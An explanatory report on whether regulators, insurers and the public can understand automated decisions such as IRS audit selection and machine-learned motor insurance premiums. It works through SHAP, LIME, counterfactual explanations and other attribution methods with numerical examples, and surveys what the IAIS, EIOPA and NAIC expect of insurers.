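# Can regulators and the public understand automated decisions?

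## What has to be explained, and to whom?

Banks, insurers and public authorities make many decisions with the help of statistical models. A lender may use one to score loan applications, and a tax office may use one to rank returns for audit. A growing share of these are machine-learning models, whose rules come from patterns in data instead of from a programmer. Some are simple enough to read, while others combine so many inputs in so many ways that the people who use them can state the result but not the reasons for it. A regulator (or supervisor), a public authority that oversees firms or people under law, can have this problem both with the models used by firms it examines and with its own.

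Since March 2021, the large-business division of the United States Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has run a model called the Line Anomaly Recommender on the tax returns of corporations with assets between $10 million and $250 million, to find returns for newly hired examiners to work on. The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), which audits the IRS, describes the process in *The IRS Could Leverage Examination Results in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The model estimates each line of a return from the other lines and compares the estimate with what the corporation reported. It uses the differences to calculate a risk score for each line and another for the whole return. Officials called classifiers review the model's output, but they do not receive the scores. The returns they judge to be high-risk go to examiners in the field, if any are free.

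So a model can select a corporation's return because, say, one deduction looked far too large relative to sales, but the classifier who reviews it will not know that this deduction was the reason. The classifier may notice the same oddity, a different one, or none. If the corporation's lawyer asked why the model had selected the return, the classifier could describe their own review but could not explain the score.

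The line scores exist, so the mathematics does not prevent the IRS from giving the classifier a reason. The IRS's model for individual taxpayers works in much the same way, and its top three issues are sent to the examiner with the return. The examiner can drop any of them or add others. Managers of the corporate model told TIGTA that its scoring does not translate into issues for examination. The arrangement could also be defended because a classifier who never sees a score cannot simply defer to it. Either way, the classifier lacks a reason because of a decision about who receives what, and a better technique for explaining models would not change that.

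In France, 57.3 percent of tax audits of businesses came from data mining in 2025, up from 13.9 percent in 2018, the finance committee of the Assemblée nationale reported in July 2026. Leduc (2024) points out in *Rapport d'information sur l'usage des nouvelles technologies dans le contrôle fiscal* that the figure leaves out the tax authority's national directorates. Unlike the American scores, each French list gathers files that show an anomaly under one specific provision, so the local staff who sort them know what kind of anomaly each file shows.

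### A firm's model and a regulator's own

Discussions of this subject often conflate two situations that differ in who owes the explanation. In one, a regulator examines a firm's model. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025) mentions, for example, that the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo has used machine learning to calculate the capital it must hold against credit risk. The bank owes its supervisor an explanation of the model, but may be unable to give one. In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, half of the respondents said they only partly understood the AI technologies they used, because other companies had supplied the models.

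In the other situation, the regulator relies on a model of its own, a type of tool known as suptech (short for supervisory technology). The regulator then has to explain its model, as the bank did. The IRS, which spent $3.9 million on contracts to develop and manage its corporate model, has to explain that model to the corporations it selects, to its auditors and, if a case gets that far, to a court. Its auditors can press for an explanation, but only by making recommendations. When the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, made four recommendations on the auditing of large partnerships, the IRS disagreed with one.

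Evidence about one situation does not settle the other. A rule that requires a bank to explain its model to a supervisor leaves open whether the supervisor can explain the model it used to select that bank for inspection. The stakes also differ, because a refused loan is a decision, whereas selection for inspection only starts an inquiry. A regulator might argue that selection therefore needs less explanation. The argument has some merit, but inquiries also burden people who have done nothing wrong, and TIGTA counts audits that change nothing as an unnecessary burden on compliant taxpayers.

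### Explainability, interpretability and transparency

Policy papers mostly use the term explainability, while academic papers mostly use interpretability. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, writing in their own names for the Financial Stability Institute at the Bank for International Settlements, distinguish the two. Explainability is how far anyone can explain to a human why a model produced its output. Interpretability is how far a human can understand the model's inner workings, and so how it arrived at the output. By these definitions, every inherently interpretable model is explainable, but an explainable model need not be interpretable, because someone may be able to give reasons for a model's output even when nobody can follow its workings.

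The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) reverses these terms. In its 2023 usage, explainability concerns how a system made a decision, while interpretability concerns why it made the decision and what the decision means to the user. A bank that promises its supervisor "explainability" could therefore be promising either reasons or an account of the mechanism, depending on the usage. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues collect other official definitions, which differ over whose understanding counts.

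| Body | What "explainability" covers | Who has to understand |
|---|---|---|
| Financial Stability Institute paper (2025) | Why the model produced an output | A human, not further specified |
| NIST (2023) | How the system made a decision | Not specified |
| US regulatory agencies, jointly (2021) | How an AI approach uses inputs to produce outputs | Not specified |
| US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (2021) | The system's decision processes and outcomes | Bank personnel |
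| UK Prudential Regulation Authority (2023) | The workings of a model, in non-technical terms | Not specified |
| OECD AI Principles | How an outcome came about, in easy-to-understand information | People whom the outcome affects |

A credit model that no customer understands could meet the Comptroller's definition but would fail the OECD's. Even a close reader can conflate the terms. CDBF's *Explainability of an AI system*, a Swiss legal commentary on the institute's paper, for example, takes explainability to cover both how a system works and why it produced its result.

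From here on, this report uses "explainability" and "interpretability" as Pérez-Cruz and colleagues define them. Transparency is a more modest standard, which requires accessible information that a model is in use, for what purpose, on which data and with what safeguards. The IRS's corporate model, for example, is partly transparent, since anyone can read which corporations it scores and how, but the published audit blacks out the data on which the IRS trains it. The model is interpretable if the agency's data scientists can trace a score through it, and explainable if a classifier can learn which lines raised a score.

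Explaining how a system produced an output does not show whether the output is right. GAO's *Tax Enforcement* examines a separate model that the IRS uses for the largest partnerships. The model draws its indicators of risk from accounting rules, tax law and a machine-learning algorithm. IRS experts decide how much weight each indicator gets, and the weighted total places the return in a risk band from "very low" to "very high". An official could explain much of a score by pointing to the weights. But GAO found that the IRS had taken the weights from interviews with its experts and had never tested them against the results of past audits.

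The model's first results are poor, and no one could have predicted them from an accurate description of its weights. According to TIGTA's *The IRS Has Yet to Develop a Successful Strategy* (2026), the model analysed 282,884 returns for the tax year 2021, and the IRS selected 82 for audit. By the end of 2025 it had closed 36 of those cases, 33 of them (92 percent) with no change to the return. That rate will probably fall, because audits that change nothing tend to close sooner. It may also be partly due to examiners being unable to trace income through many tiers of partners. But even if every remaining case ends in an adjustment, 40 percent of the selected audits will have changed nothing, compared with 47 percent of partnership audits in general.

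### One output or the whole model

A local explanation accounts for a single output. To take an invented example, the IRS's corporate model might have scored a return high mainly because the corporation reported three times the repair costs expected from the rest of its filing. A global explanation describes how the model behaves across all returns, for instance that gaps in deductions raise the total score more than gaps in income do.

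Pérez-Cruz and colleagues regard global explanation as mainly for developers, validators and regulators, and local explanation as mainly for individual customers. This division suits a supervisor reviewing a bank's model, but it works less well when the regulator runs the model, because its staff then have to answer for individual cases. Both kinds of explanation can also miss some faults. The IRS ran its partnership model only once for 2021, so it never scored 2,204 qualifying returns that arrived after February 2023. TIGTA thought this could let large partnerships evade a layer of review. Even perfect explanations of the scoring and of each selected return would not have revealed the omission. An outsider could find it only by learning how the agency used the model.

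Explanations also differ in where they come from. Labour inspectorates, too, select firms by computer; EU-OSHA's *The future role of big data and machine learning* describes a Norwegian tool for targeting high-risk companies. Suppose a very simple tool asks whether a building firm has had an accident in the past two years, whether its crews work at height, and whether anyone has inspected it since 2020. If the answers are yes, yes and no, the firm goes to the top of the list. This small decision tree is an inherently interpretable model because anyone can read the reason for the result from the tree itself.

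Suppose the inspectorate replaces the tree with a neural network, a model made of many simple calculations with thousands of adjustable numbers or more, and gives it two hundred facts about each firm. Nobody can read such a model, but an analyst can change the facts one at a time, run it again, and report that the firm's score drops sharply when the accident is removed. Her report is a post hoc explanation, an account produced after the fact by a separate method. SHAP, a widely used method of this type, assigns each input a share of the output. The tree's branches are the actual steps that lead to a score, whereas the analyst's account is separate from the model and can be wrong. Her account is faithful if it reflects what the model computed, rather than merely sounding plausible.

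### Four audiences

An official who acts on a score has to check it first and justify it later. Datatilsynet, the Norwegian data protection authority, looked at the welfare agency NAV's model for predicting sickness absence and stressed that advisers need insight into how it works so that they can weigh its prediction independently, whether or not they follow it. Leduc reports that an official in the French tax authority always examines a targeted file to check that the grounds for selecting it are sound. The official can do this only if those grounds are visible. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence May Help IRS Close Tax Gap* warns that the IRS risks being unable to explain how it selected taxpayers for some of its more burdensome audits. GAO found that the IRS had not finished documenting key components and technical specifications of the AI models it uses to select returns for its compliance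 research.

Validators want something else, because their job is to find faults. They are people who did not build the model, and they work under model risk management, the routines a firm uses to document, check, monitor and limit its models. They have to judge whether the model's theory and assumptions hold and where it fails. An insurer whose model underprices a type of risk may not notice until the losses arrive, so the cases a model passes over matter as much to validators as the ones it flags. GAO found that the IRS had tested its partnership models on returns the models had marked as potentially risky, and had drawn no sample from the whole population. The IRS's experts therefore had little chance of discovering what the models missed.

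A person or firm affected by an automated decision needs to be able to correct a mistake or contest a judgement. *Why the biggest AI challenge may be explaining what it does*, from OSFI, Canada's supervisor of banks and insurers, describes an imaginary bank customer who asks the reason for a decision and is told that it is "super complicated". The customer cannot act on that answer. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues give an example of an explanation the customer could use: "your mortgage would have been approved if your average debt was 15% lower". The customer could then check the debt figure, pay off some of the debt, or argue that debt should count for less. Such a statement is a counterfactual explanation, which gives the smallest change in the inputs that would have changed the outcome.

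Firms can be harder to help. The French tax authority gives each company a fraud score based on its links to fraudulent companies, and Leduc notes that officials use the score once they have found some other risk. A company with faultless returns could score badly because of the companies it is linked to. To correct an error, it would have to know which link affected its score, and the evidence may be in another taxpayer's file.

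A court has to decide whether the authority acted lawfully and on correct facts, perhaps years after the model produced the score. For that it needs a record of the inputs, the version of the model, the score, and what the official saw and did. Running the model again may not replace that record. For example, the IRS retrains its corporate model on each year's returns and usually runs it at least twice a year, so a later run need not reproduce the score that put a corporation on the list. The Swiss financial supervisor FINMA has said of AI in banks and insurers that results cannot be critically assessed if nobody can understand, explain or reproduce them.

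### A matter of degree

A supervisor asked whether a model is explainable may have to answer "yes, to a certain extent", as Pérez-Cruz and colleagues put it. One reason is the model's size. A decision tree with three questions is easy to follow, but no one could hold a tree with three thousand in mind, even though it has the same form. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite work based on cognitive load theory which suggests that people can follow only about seven rules. The term "inherently interpretable" therefore describes a model's form, and as the model grows, the term becomes a weaker guarantee that people can understand it.

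How much explanation is enough also depends on the stakes. Canada's OSFI and the Global Risk Institute name four factors that should decide it: what needs explaining, the audience, how much the use matters, and the complexity of the model. FINMA likewise examined explainability more closely where a firm had to justify its decisions to clients, investors, employees, auditors or FINMA itself.

Explanations also differ in how much of the model's output they cover. The three issues that the IRS sends to an examiner leave out most of what the model computed about a taxpayer's return. They are enough to start an audit, because the examiner will look at the books anyway, but they would give a validator little basis for checking the model.

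## Why can an underwriter be unable to explain a premium?

An insurance underwriter decides whether to insure a customer and on what terms. In motor insurance, a model usually calculates the premium and the underwriter passes it on. Whether the underwriter can explain that premium depends largely on the form of the model.

### A premium anyone can retrace

Over the past two decades, the generalised linear model (GLM) has become the standard way to price motor and home insurance. Earlier methods analysed one characteristic at a time. If young drivers tend to live in cities, such a method counts part of their extra risk twice, once under age and once under address. A GLM avoids this by estimating both effects together.

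In the form that insurers usually choose for pricing, the effects add up on a logarithmic scale:

log(expected cost) = b₀ + b₁ × young + b₂ × city

Here "young" and "city" equal 1 if the driver has the trait and 0 if not. Undoing the logarithm turns the sum into a product, so the insurer can publish the whole model as a base rate and a table of factors. Suppose the base rate is 500 a year and the factors are 1.6 for a young driver and 1.2 for a city address. Leaving aside expenses and profit, a young driver in the city pays 500 × 1.6 × 1.2 = 960.

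Anyone with the table, including the customer, can recalculate that figure and see that the same driver would pay 800 outside the city. A critic can also challenge a specific factor. For example, the factor of 1.6 is wrong if young drivers do not cost the insurer 60 percent more than otherwise similar drivers.

Real tables are longer than this, and a GLM can become hard to read too. For example, once an actuary adds a term that combines the driver's age with the car's age, no single factor gives the effect of being young.

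### A premium that no table of factors gives

Suppose the insurer replaces the GLM with a boosted-tree model, which combines many small decision trees. The two models' results match for three types of driver and differ for the fourth.

| Driver | Table of factors | Boosted trees |
|---|---|---|
| Neither young nor in the city | 500 | 500 |
| Young, outside the city | 800 | 800 |
| Older, in the city | 600 | 600 |
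| Young and in the city | 960 | 1,300 |

No choice of base rate and two factors reproduces the last column. The quote of 500 fixes the base rate, the quote of 800 then fixes the factor for youth at 1.6, and the quote of 600 fixes the factor for the city at 1.2. Multiplying the three gives 960 for a young person in the city, but the boosted model quotes 1,300. Adding fixed amounts instead gives only 900 (500 + 300 + 100). The boosted model adds 300 to the premium for being young outside the city and 700 inside it. Statisticians call this an interaction, meaning that the effect of one characteristic depends on another.

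With only two traits, an actuary could fix the table by adding a single factor of about 1.35 for young drivers in the city. But 20 yes-or-no traits give 190 pairs, 1,140 triples and more than a million types of customer. A table with a factor for every combination that mattered could become as hard to read as the trees.

Boosted trees find such combinations without anyone looking for them. The training program starts with the same estimate for every past customer and measures how far that estimate is from what each customer cost. It fits a small tree to these errors, adds a fraction of the tree's correction to each estimate, and repeats the process with the remaining errors. If a tree tests the address only on the branch for young drivers, it can apply a correction to young city drivers alone.

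Suppose the model already prices everyone correctly except young city drivers, whom it quotes 900 instead of 1,300. If the program adds a tenth of each correction, the next tree raises their quote by 40 and the one after that by 36, a tenth of the remaining 360. At that rate it takes 44 trees to close 99 percent of the gap. In practice, one tree may divide drivers at age 23 and another at 26, and many also use the car or the mileage. The extra 400 is then spread across hundreds of trees, and no single tree contains the whole correction for young city drivers.

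The same inputs always produce the same premium of 1,300, and an underwriter with the model file could list what each tree contributed. The list might contain several thousand small numbers that add up exactly to the premium, but it would be no use to the customer.

An insurer may still have good reason to prefer the trees. If young city drivers do cost 1,300 on average, an insurer that charges them 960 loses 340 on each, and it will attract more of them as its rivals raise their prices. But the higher figure may come from only a handful of such drivers in the training data, two or three of whom had terrible accidents. The quote is the same in both cases, so the underwriter cannot tell from it whether the extra risk is real or a coincidence.

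### Who in the insurer knows what

Someone else in the company may know more, but the knowledge is usually spread among several people. The actuary knows the claims records and how the insurer turns an expected cost into a premium. Actuaries also answer to a profession, and under one of its standards in the United States, another qualified actuary should be able to judge from an actuary's report whether the work is reasonable. The Actuarial Association of Europe, AAE (2025), cites such standards, and the disciplinary bodies behind them, in arguing that actuaries have a distinctive contribution to make to the governance of AI. It is speaking for its own members, but few data scientists work under comparable rules. Boosted trees make the standard harder to meet. Their results depend on the data and the training procedure as well as the type of model, so a report that only names the method gives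 the second actuary very little basis for judging the work.

The data scientist knows how the team cleaned the data, which inputs it constructed and how many decision trees it allowed in the model. That can be enough to show that the model predicts well overall without showing why one driver's premium is 1,300. The people who build a model also tend to write its explanations, and they may answer the questions that interest modellers, while a customer is more likely to ask why a colleague with a similar car pays less.

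Some of the knowledge may be outside the company. A vendor that supplies a score for each address, or the whole pricing model, may not disclose its data and methods. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC) brings together the insurance regulators of the American states. According to its minutes of an August meeting (NAIC, 2026), Edin Imsirovic of AM Best, an agency that rates insurers, said that the right to test a vendor's model, or to receive notice of important updates, can be much harder to obtain than other controls.

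Imsirovic also said that when he asks insurers about governance, their most consistent answer is that a human is in the loop. He mostly hears this in conversation and has seen little documentation of it. For a motor premium, that human may well be the underwriter, who has the application and the price but doesn't know why one led to the other.

### What a rate filing has to show

American insurers often have to justify their prices before charging them. In a rate filing, an insurer submits its proposed rates to the state regulator, explains how it arrived at them and answers questions. In many states, regulators may look more closely at a large price change or a new kind of model.

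The GLM suited this procedure because a regulator could go down the table, compare each factor with the claims data, look at a statistical test of whether its effect might be due to chance, and query anything odd. Even so, in a 2017 NAIC survey, the largest group of respondents named complex filings, or a lack of resources or expertise, as a key obstacle to reviewing GLMs and other predictive models. Thirty-three state regulators said tools for reviewing GLMs would help them, and 34 said the same about tools for more advanced models.

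The NAIC responded with guidance on reviewing predictive models, which focused on GLMs but included several questions that apply to any pricing model. Under the guidance, a regulator should find out how much the model would change existing customers' premiums and how the insurer will explain the change to those who ask. Each input should have an intuitive or demonstrable relationship to expected losses or expenses, and the resulting prices must not discriminate unfairly.

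Boosted trees make the question about inputs much harder to answer. The regulator has no single factor for youth to check, because the effect of youth is 300 in one place, 700 in another and perhaps something else for a different car. The usual tests of statistical significance do not apply either. A model can also pass a review of each input and still contain a bad combination. For example, youth and a city address may each have a sound relationship to losses even if the extra 400 for having both is based on a few unlucky drivers.

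An insurer that files such a model therefore has to add post hoc explanations, such as a ranking of the inputs or a breakdown of an individual quote. The regulator then has to consider whether those explanations accurately reflect the model. This difficulty helped keep machine learning out of insurance pricing while other industries were adopting it.

### What supervisors now expect

The broadest guidance is from the International Association of Insurance Supervisors (IAIS), which has members from more than 200 jurisdictions. Its *Application Paper on the supervision of artificial intelligence* (2025) advises supervisors to require insurers to be able to "meaningfully explain" the outcomes of their AI systems, especially where these could materially affect customers or the insurer's solvency. A meaningful explanation gives understandable, transparent and relevant insights into how the system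 makes its decisions, which is closer to what Pérez-Cruz and colleagues call interpretability.

The IAIS describes several ways for an insurer to comply. It could use only simple models, deploy a complex model together with tools such as SHAP, or use a complex model only to test and refine a traditional one. With the last approach, the actuary in the example would notice young city drivers in the boosted trees' results, check their claims, and add a factor of 1.35 to the table. The customer's premium would then come from a table that anyone could follow. The insurer would lose any accuracy from combinations too small or too numerous to add, but that seems acceptable for a motor premium.

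The IAIS suggests that insurers "could instead consider alternative simpler models" where the risks are high or the explanation tools are inadequate, but it leaves the choice to them. It is firmer that explanations should suit their audience. Customers need plain language and might receive, on request, a breakdown of the main factors in their premium. Supervisors and auditors need more technical detail, for example on how the insurer collected its data, how much each input matters and why the developers made their choices.

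The *Opinion on AI Governance and Risk Management* (2025) from EIOPA, the European Union's insurance authority, takes a similar position. It is addressed to national supervisors and covers motor premiums, but not the pricing of life and health insurance for individuals, which the EU's AI Act treats as high-risk and regulates separately. Under the Opinion, insurers should be able to give authorities a "global and comprehensive explanation" of how a system functions. They should also tell customers who ask, in simple language, how the system influenced a decision that materially affects them.

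EIOPA also allows an insurer to make up for a lack of explanation with stronger guardrails and more human oversight, but only for uses that have no suitable alternative. An insurer assessing photographs of damaged cars has no table of factors to go back to, but one setting motor premiums does, and would have to argue that the table is unsuitable because it is less accurate. EIOPA acknowledges that accuracy and explainability often conflict but doesn't specify how much of one an insurer may give up for the other.

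In the United States, the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC) adopted a bulletin on insurers' use of AI in December 2023. The bulletin is neither a model law nor a regulation, as InsuranceNewsNet's *NAIC's 2026 AI evaluation pilot moves ahead as industry balks* points out. In March 2026, 12 states began testing a questionnaire for insurers. According to *What To Do If You Receive an NAIC AI Systems Evaluation Tool*, a guide by the law firm Foley & Lardner, its four parts cover how much an insurer uses AI, how it governs that use, the details of high-risk systems and the data behind them. Some states have used the questionnaire in examinations already planned, and others have sent it out separately.

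The revised version, the NAIC's *AI Risk Evaluation Supplement*, includes a request for an inventory of models and new questions about explainability and the oversight of outside models. The NAIC aimed to adopt it at its autumn 2026 meeting. Even if adopted, it would only help regulators ask for an explanation, without defining what makes one sufficient.

The supplement treats GLMs as an example of machine learning, so it covers both the premium of 960 and the premium of 1,300, although a regulator can end the inquiry after the first set of answers. In Europe, by contrast, EIOPA quotes European Commission guidelines that exclude some systems based on long-established methods, such as linear or logistic regression, from the definition of AI. EIOPA adds that insurance law requires proportionate governance of mathematical models whether or not they count as AI.

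The American questionnaire also covers models when an underwriter signs off on the decision. Life insurers asked the NAIC to leave out algorithms that do not make decisions autonomously, but regulators kept them in because they still influence the people who decide, according to the minutes (NAIC, 2026).

### Forty percent of what?

The IAIS paper includes a sample explanation for a customer, based on SHAP. The explanation attributes the premium primarily to "driving history (40% impact)", followed by vehicle type at 30% and location at 20%. These add up to 90%, so minor factors presumably account for the rest. But the customer can't tell from the explanation what the percentages are percentages of.

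These percentages can hardly be shares of the whole premium. In the table of factors, the base rate of 500, which every customer pays, makes up 52 percent of the young city driver's 960. Age and address together can account for at most the other 48 percent. For three characteristics to explain 90 percent of a premium, the base rate could make up no more than 10 percent of it.

The percentages might instead be shares of the difference between this premium and an average one, which is closer to what SHAP measures. But some characteristics raise a premium and others lower it. Suppose the average is 700 and a customer pays 800, because driving history adds 250, location adds 50 and the type of vehicle takes off 200. As shares of the difference of 100, these are 250 percent, 50 percent and minus 200 percent. To get positive percentages that add up to 100, the insurer would have to ignore the minus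 sign and divide by the total of 500. The customer would then read that the vehicle had a "40% impact" and might well replace it, even though it was lowering the premium.

Even when every factor moves the premium in the same direction, each factor's share of the change depends on a convention about the order in which they are applied. The young city driver's premium of 960 is 460 above the base rate. If the insurer applies the factor for age first, age accounts for 300 of that, or 65 percent. If it applies the factor for the city first, age accounts for 360, or 78 percent. Both calculations are correct. SHAP averages each factor's contribution over the possible orders, and the next section applies it to the premium of 1,300.

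The IAIS offers the sentence only as a possible explanation, and warns in a footnote that the tools have technical limitations that insurers need to document. The customer will see the sentence but not the documentation. An insurer could avoid percentages by running the model again with one fact changed. It could tell the young city driver that she would pay 800 outside the city, and that an older driver at her address would pay 600. Both figures come directly from the model, and next to her own 1,300 they show that the combination of her age and address is expensive, but not whether the insurer has good evidence for charging extra for it.

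### Insurers' objections

Insurers have resisted more detailed requirements. In *AI supervision of the insurance industry must be 'balanced and proportionate'* (2025), the Global Federation of Insurance Associations (GFIA) warned the IAIS that overly prescriptive guidance could quickly become obsolete and keep the industry from benefiting from AI. Insurance Europe, the European trade body, told EIOPA that new obligations would add nothing to consumer protection and could severely hamper innovation. It also doubted EIOPA's assurance that its draft set no new requirements.

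The IAIS largely accepted objections to the form of its draft paper. In its *Resolution of public consultation comments on draft Application Paper*, it replied that the paper sets no new standards and offers guidance, not checklists. It also added a section on matching supervision to risk. Insurers had complained that the paper's definition of AI could cover mathematical models they had used for years. The IAIS kept the definition but shifted the emphasis to systems that act autonomously and adapt. It gave a similar answer to critics who wanted the paper to demand more. When the organisation ForHumanity objected that the paper did not require independent audits, the IAIS replied that it was not introducing requirements.

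The federation has a point about techniques. A rule requiring every insurer to use SHAP would tie them to one method, with its known weaknesses, long after better ones had appeared. The point is weaker for rules about what an explanation should contain. For example, a rule that insurers must say what any percentage is a percentage of would not go out of date.

A full explanation of a premium could also reveal trade secrets. An insurer may have spent years discovering which combinations of traits are expensive to insure, and a rival could copy its findings. The IAIS accepts that insurers have to protect such secrets and that they may be unable to tell customers much about fraud detection. Its sample explanation for a suspicious claim is that the timing and nature of the incident "matched patterns requiring additional verification". This gives an honest claimant little to respond to, but more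 detail could help people commit fraud. Neither concern is a strong reason to withhold the details from a supervisor who can keep them confidential.

Confidentiality is a bigger problem when a vendor holds the secret, because the insurer itself may not have an explanation to give. The IAIS advises insurers to obtain adequate information from their suppliers, such as through contracts, and EIOPA also suggests external audits and testing. The NAIC is planning a registry of vendors, but the law firm Alston & Bird notes that it is not meant to license vendors or relieve insurers of their duty to check what they buy. An insurer can test a vendor's model by submitting invented drivers and comparing the quotes, and so discover that youth and a city address together cost 1,300. But it may have no right to inspect the data that would show whether the vendor had data on enough such drivers to justify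 that figure.

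## How much can explanation methods recover?

Most post hoc explanation methods run a model on many altered inputs and summarise how the output changes, automating what an insurer does when it tests a vendor's model with invented drivers. This works with almost any model. But the methods differ in which inputs they alter and how they summarise the results, and the explanation can depend heavily on those choices.

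The boosted-tree model for motor premiums is small enough to work through each method by hand. Outside the city, the premium is 500 for an older driver and 800 for a young driver. In the city, it is 600 for an older driver and 1,300 for a young driver.

### Shapley values and SHAP

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide the proceeds of a joint venture among its members. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) applied it to machine learning under the name SHAP. SHAP replaces the members with the model's inputs and assigns each input a share of the difference between the customer's premium and a reference customer's.

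Suppose the reference is the driver who pays 500. SHAP changes this driver's facts into those of the young city driver, one at a time, and records how much each change adds. If age changes first, the premium goes from 500 to 800 and then to 1,300, so youth adds 300 and the city adds 500. If the address changes first, the premium goes from 500 to 600 and then to 1,300, so the city adds 100 and youth adds 700. SHAP takes the average of the two orders:

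youth = (300 + 700) / 2 = 500

city = (500 + 100) / 2 = 300

Together these make up the whole gap of 800, with 62.5 percent for youth and 37.5 percent for the city. With n inputs, the amount for input i is

φᵢ = Σ [s! (n − s − 1)! / n!] × [v(S and i) − v(S)]

The sum runs over every group S of the other inputs, and s is the number of inputs in S. The term v(S) is the premium the model calculates when the inputs in S have the customer's values and the rest have the reference values. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. With 20 inputs there are more than 500,000 such groups, so programs usually estimate the sum from a sample or use a shortcut designed for trees.

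Lundberg and Lee proved that, among explanations that add up an amount for each input, only this division has a certain set of desirable properties. Their proof doesn't specify which reference to use, though, and the amounts depend on that choice.

| Reference | Reference premium | Due to youth | Due to the city |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older driver outside the city | 500 | 500 | 300 |
| Older driver in the city | 600 | 700 | 0 |
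| Young driver outside the city | 800 | 0 | 500 |
| Average of 100 customers | 650 | 480 | 170 |

The last row is closest to how firms normally use SHAP, which is to compare the customer with a set of other customers. The hypothetical set here has 100 customers, of whom 40 are older drivers outside the city, 40 are older drivers in the city, 10 are young drivers outside the city, and 10 are young drivers in the city.

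All four rows are correct, because they answer different questions. The young driver pays more than her mother, who pays 600 at the same address, because of her age, and more than a friend her own age, who pays 800 in a village, because she lives in the city. A figure of 62.5 percent for age explains neither difference, because it compares her with an older driver outside the city.

Programs also differ in how they treat correlated inputs. Suppose young drivers tend to buy red cars. One version of SHAP fills in each missing fact from customers who resemble this one in the known facts, so it can attribute part of the premium to red paint even if the model ignores colour. Another version fills in missing facts without regard to the known ones. It correctly attributes none of the premium to colour in that case, but it may make the model price drivers who can't exist, such as a 19-year-old with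 30 years of driving experience.

### LIME

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, fits a simple model around one case. It invents customers by altering the real customer's facts at random, gets the model's quote for each, and looks for a simple formula that comes close to those quotes. Errors on customers who resemble the real one count for more. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, write the goal as choosing the simple model g that minimises

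Σ π(x′) × [f(x′) − g(x′)]² + Ω(g)

Here f is the original model, x′ is an invented customer, π(x′) is the weight for similarity, and Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity, such as the number of inputs g uses. The most common form of SHAP solves the same problem with different weights and a different penalty.

With two yes-or-no facts there are only four types of driver to fit. Suppose the young city driver gets a weight of 1, a driver who differs in one fact gets a third, and one who differs in both gets a ninth. Leaving out the penalty, the best additive formula is

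premium ≈ 275 + 600 × young + 400 × city

This gives 1,275 for the young city driver, close to her actual premium of 1,300. For the older driver outside the city it gives 275, but the model's premium is 500. That error is acceptable in a local explanation, as long as nobody uses the explanation for the older driver's premium.

But someone also has to choose the weights. If all four types count equally, the formula assigns 500 to youth and 300 to the city. As the weights concentrate on the young city driver's closest neighbours, the amounts move towards 700 and 500. LIME's results therefore depend on the width of the neighbourhood, much as SHAP's depend on the reference, and a customer is even less likely to be told the width than the reference.

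### Counterfactual search

A counterfactual search looks for the customer most similar to this one who would have got a better result:

minimise distance(x, x′) so that f(x′) ≤ target

If the young city driver wants to pay no more than 800, the search finds two ways to get there by changing a single fact. She would pay 800 if she lived outside the city, or 600 if she were older. Which change is smaller depends on how the insurer compares moving house with waiting a few years. If she wants to pay no more than 700, moving is not enough, and she has to wait until she is older.

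Unlike Shapley amounts, the savings don't add up to the price difference being explained. The two changes would save her 500 and 700, a total of 1,200, but she pays only 800 more than the older driver outside the city. Each saving includes the extra 400 for being both young and in the city, because either change would remove it.

The number of possible counterfactual explanations also grows quickly with the number of inputs. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) counted them on German Credit, a standard dataset with 20 facts about each of 1,000 loan applicants. With a common type of opaque model, every applicant had more than 100 different explanations. A bank would have to pick one or a few to send each applicant.

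### Tools for the whole model

Global explanations need other tools. Permutation importance shuffles one input among the customers and measures how much worse the predictions become:

importance = error after shuffling − error before shuffling

If the model predicts the same 100 customers' costs exactly, its average error starts at 0. Shuffling their ages puts 32 of them in the wrong age group on average. The error is 700 for the half who live in the city and 300 for the half who live outside it, so the average error across all 100 customers rises to 160. Shuffling the addresses instead puts 50 customers in the wrong place on average. The error is 100 for the 40 older ones and 500 for the 10 younger ones, so the average error rises to 90. Age therefore seems 1.8 times as important as address. If the validator squares the errors before averaging them, which is common, age seems 3.2 times as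 important.

Partial dependence shows the average premium if every customer had the same value of one input:

PD(young) = average of f(young, each customer's own address)

If all 100 customers were young, the average premium would be 1,050, and if they were all older it would be 550. A chart of these averages would therefore show that youth adds 500, although it adds 300 outside the city and 700 inside. A supervisor could see this difference with a variant that Pérez-Cruz and colleagues mention, the individual conditional expectation plot, which draws a separate line for each customer.

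### Different models with the same explanation

Suppose three insurers all quote the young city driver 1,300 and give her the same Shapley explanation: compared with a driver who pays 500, her youth adds 500 and her address adds 300. Their prices could still look like this:

| Driver | Insurer A | Insurer B | Insurer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older, outside the city | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| Young, outside the city | 800 | 1,000 | 1,400 |
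| Older, in the city | 600 | 800 | 1,200 |
| Young, in the city | 1,300 | 1,300 | 1,300 |

If she moved out of the city, insurer A would charge her 500 less and insurer B 300 less, but insurer C would charge her 100 more. Insurer C's prices are strange, but the explanation doesn't rule them out. She might reasonably take "your address adds 300" to mean that moving would save her 300, but that is true only for insurer B.

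*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a general result of this kind for every feature attribution method with two properties. First, the amounts the method assigns to the inputs must add up to the gap between the output and the reference. Second, if the model adds up separate effects, the amount for each input must depend only on that input's own effect. SHAP has both properties.

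Suppose someone tries to use these amounts to work out whether raising an input would raise or lower the output. For classes of models as flexible as neural networks, the theorem shows that

sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

Sensitivity and specificity are the rates at which the person correctly recognises each of the two possible behaviours, in the worst case among the models. A coin toss also gives a sum of 1, so without further assumptions, using the amounts is no better than guessing.

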